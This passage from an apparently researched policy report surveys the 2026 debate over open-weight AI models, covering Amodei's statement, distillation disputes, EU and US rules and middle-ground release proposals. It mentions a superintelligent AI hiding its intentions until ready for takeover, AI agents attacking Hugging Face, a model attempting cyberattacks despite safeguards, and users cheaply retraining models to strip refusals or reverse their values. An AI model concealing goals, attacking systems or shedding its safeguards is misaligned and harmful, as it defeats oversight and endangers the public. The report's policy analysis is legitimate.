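Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement on the company's website on 27 July to answer accusations that it wanted a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. He writes that Anthropic has never advocated such a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and the worst model might be one that its developer never releases. His secondary fear is misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may be riskier here, because developers can't easily add safeguards, monitor use or withdraw the model. But a ban on use by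 American businesses wouldn't stop this misuse, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei wants three other measures: tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agrees with the letter about access and competition, but disagrees that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wants tests before release to settle such questions.

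Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since it sells access to closed models. But mandatory tests would also apply to its own products, so self-interest doesn't fully explain his proposal.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes restrictions more firmly. It argues that open models are not inherently more dangerous than equally powerful closed ones, and that the greater risk at present is that the government will harm innovation and liberty by favouring one kind. Open models cost less, suit special uses and make it harder for a government to interfere with access to information. Cato accepts that some concerns about Chinese models in some infrastructure are valid, but its article never addresses how easily users can remove safeguards, which is the main reason critics treat open models differently. The article also wrongly attributes the attack on Hugging Face to Claude, when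 OpenAI's agents carried it out.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who worries about existential risk from AI, takes a neutral position in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He expects that open weights won't be sustainable in the long run, but he doesn't want to spend political effort on a ban now. He argues that governments react strongly to disasters but are poor at acting before them, so campaigners should press for early action only when waiting for the first disaster would be too late.

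He thinks this is true of a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready, but not of hacking, where a damaging attack would prompt a ban long before the internet collapsed. Biological terrorism worries him more, but he expects AI to make a small attack somewhat deadlier before it makes a catastrophic one possible, which would give governments a warning. He acknowledges that the best objection to this is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that the catastrophic attack might come first.

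Waiting has another drawback that he underrates. A ban after the first disaster would stop new releases but wouldn't remove the weights used to cause it. The criminals would keep their copies, and law-abiding users would probably lose access to newer models for defence.

Alexander also says today's situation is less frightening than the one he feared in 2016, because people who have open weights can use a model but not improve it. Self-alignment weakens that assumption somewhat. SAO mostly improves how a model answers, so his point largely holds for the abilities that worry him. His point is less certain for skills a model already partly has, such as the maths that majority voting improved.

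None of these parties discusses self-alignment by name. NTIA and Kapoor and colleagues write about users who fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards, and Alexander about users who retrain it to hack. The signatories of the July letter mention "self-improving models" once, as something organisations could own, without defining the term. Amodei refers to guardrails in general. The parties treat retraining as cheap and possible for anyone, so a method that makes it cheaper wouldn't change most of their arguments.

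### The dispute over distillation

Distillation connects the debate to self-alignment more directly. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of extracting Claude's capabilities through fake accounts. In testimony to a House committee that April, Yusuf Mahmood cited Anthropic's post on the subject, a letter from OpenAI, and a report from Google's security researchers.

In his July statement, Amodei says that distillation takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch, so it lets Chinese companies partly evade the limits on chip exports. He thinks it can bring them to within a few months of the best American models, but not past them.

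The signatories of the July letter describe distillation as a widely used and legitimate technique, and ask policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. Willison was surprised that the letter defended it. OpenAI signed the letter, although its own terms of use have restricted distillation.

Both sides condemn unlawful extraction and want targeted measures against it, but neither explains where ordinary distillation ends and extraction begins. For example, a university that has Claude rate 60,000 pairs of answers could be breaking the provider's terms, but it is not running an industrial operation.

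If closed providers detect and block more of this use, self-alignment should become more valuable, because it needs no access to their models. None of the parties draws this inference. It applies most clearly to verdicts, which a model can supply for itself. A developer could also use a large open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

Distillation from a stronger model can bring new abilities, and self-alignment is a much poorer substitute for developers who want them. Closing access would therefore hurt a company trying to catch up with the best models more than a small laboratory that only wants a better assistant. It would also leave providers unable to see some malicious training.

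### The rules at the end of 2026

The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some of its requirements. A developer who publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must give to regulators and to companies that build on their models. The developer still needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the model's training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Developers of these models have to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

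Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, people who modify a model generally acquire duties of their own when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about $4.3 \times 10^{23}$ operations by the usual rule of thumb, so the threshold for that model is about $1.4 \times 10^{23}$. The SAO training estimated earlier takes about $6.5 \times 10^{18}$, roughly 22,000 times less. The threshold depends on computing power, not on how much the model's behaviour changes, so someone could reverse a model's values without becoming responsible for it as a developer, although laws on what people do with the model would still apply.

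The United States has no comparable law. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review before release. At a closed meeting on 4 August, officials told companies that the programme wouldn't cover Chinese open-weight models, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) describes the exemption as covering all open models, "at least for now". Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* the day after the meeting that officials had also said they were considering whether to include open models later.

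The exemption doesn't prevent the government from testing a model after its release. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Department on 13 August about an evaluation of Kimi K3 that CAISI and UK AISI conducted jointly in July. The model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting to develop cyberattacks.

Congress is considering the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which promotes open models. A House subcommittee passed the bill on 1 September, five days after its introduction, and sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee. It would direct the Commerce Department to identify barriers to the use of American open models and work with companies to remove them, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The department would also have to publicise the risks of models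 from foreign adversaries. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, published by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, calls this a double standard.

A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, would base duties on what a system can do. Companies that train the most capable models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review, while companies that only use other developers' tools would have the lightest duties. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the wider package of AI bills, hoped for a December vote.

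The November midterm elections left House Republicans less time to pass their AI legislation. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). House Republicans hope to pass the legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Pending bills, including the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, will lapse if they don't pass by then, and their supporters would have to reintroduce them.

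### Middle courses

Several proposals fall between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Their value depends partly on whether they still work once users can realign a model themselves.

In a **staged release**, a developer gives access to more and more people over time, so that researchers can find problems before the weights are public. NTIA notes that serious research on a model's effects on society can take weeks to years. By comparison, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks. The delay helps most if testers use it to retrain the model as an attacker would. It offers no protection after full release.

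Developers can also give the weights only to vetted researchers. Meta tried this with the original LLaMA in 2023, and the weights leaked. Vetting can slow the spread of a model, but one careless or dishonest recipient can make the weights public.

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the original training, as OpenAI did with some biology texts for gpt-oss. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as a promising way to make open models safer. Self-alignment can undo refusals more easily than filtering, because a model can't learn a missing fact by judging its own answers. An attacker could still train the model on the missing texts. Filtering also does little against propaganda or fraud, which need no rare knowledge, and it would be hard to remove hacking skills without damaging ordinary programming ability.

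The mandatory tests Amodei proposes would apply only to sufficiently capable models and exempt most work by universities and start-ups. An article in Just Security proposes common standards for every model, open or closed, American or foreign, with limits on measurable risks such as jailbreaks and hidden backdoors. It concedes that the US standards agency can't make such standards binding.

Jailbreak tests measure safeguards, but users of an open model can replace them. Tests of open models should therefore include versions retrained by the testers, or they will understate the risk. Thresholds would leave small models unrestricted, including all those in the SAO experiments. This would protect access for small laboratories, but it would not prevent whatever fraud and propaganda small models make possible.

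American companies want permission to cooperate against security threats without breaking competition law, and Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting it if they release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule. Each model would first undergo an independent risk evaluation. The think tank says that fear of distillation is one reason companies keep even their older models closed. It admits that the released models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' intellectual property, and that few models may meet all three conditions.

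A company can publish how it trained a model without releasing the weights. This works when the model is expensive to reproduce. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million in rented computing time in 2024, and the largest models today cost far more. But without the weights, outsiders can't study a model's internal workings or repeat an experiment exactly.

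For self-alignment, this compromise protects very little, because the method works on models that are already public. If Yin and colleagues had kept their trained version of Gemma private, anyone could still have downloaded Google's original and followed the paper at little cost. Withholding the method instead would slow down honest researchers, but probably not for long, since the method consists of a few prompts and a published training formula.
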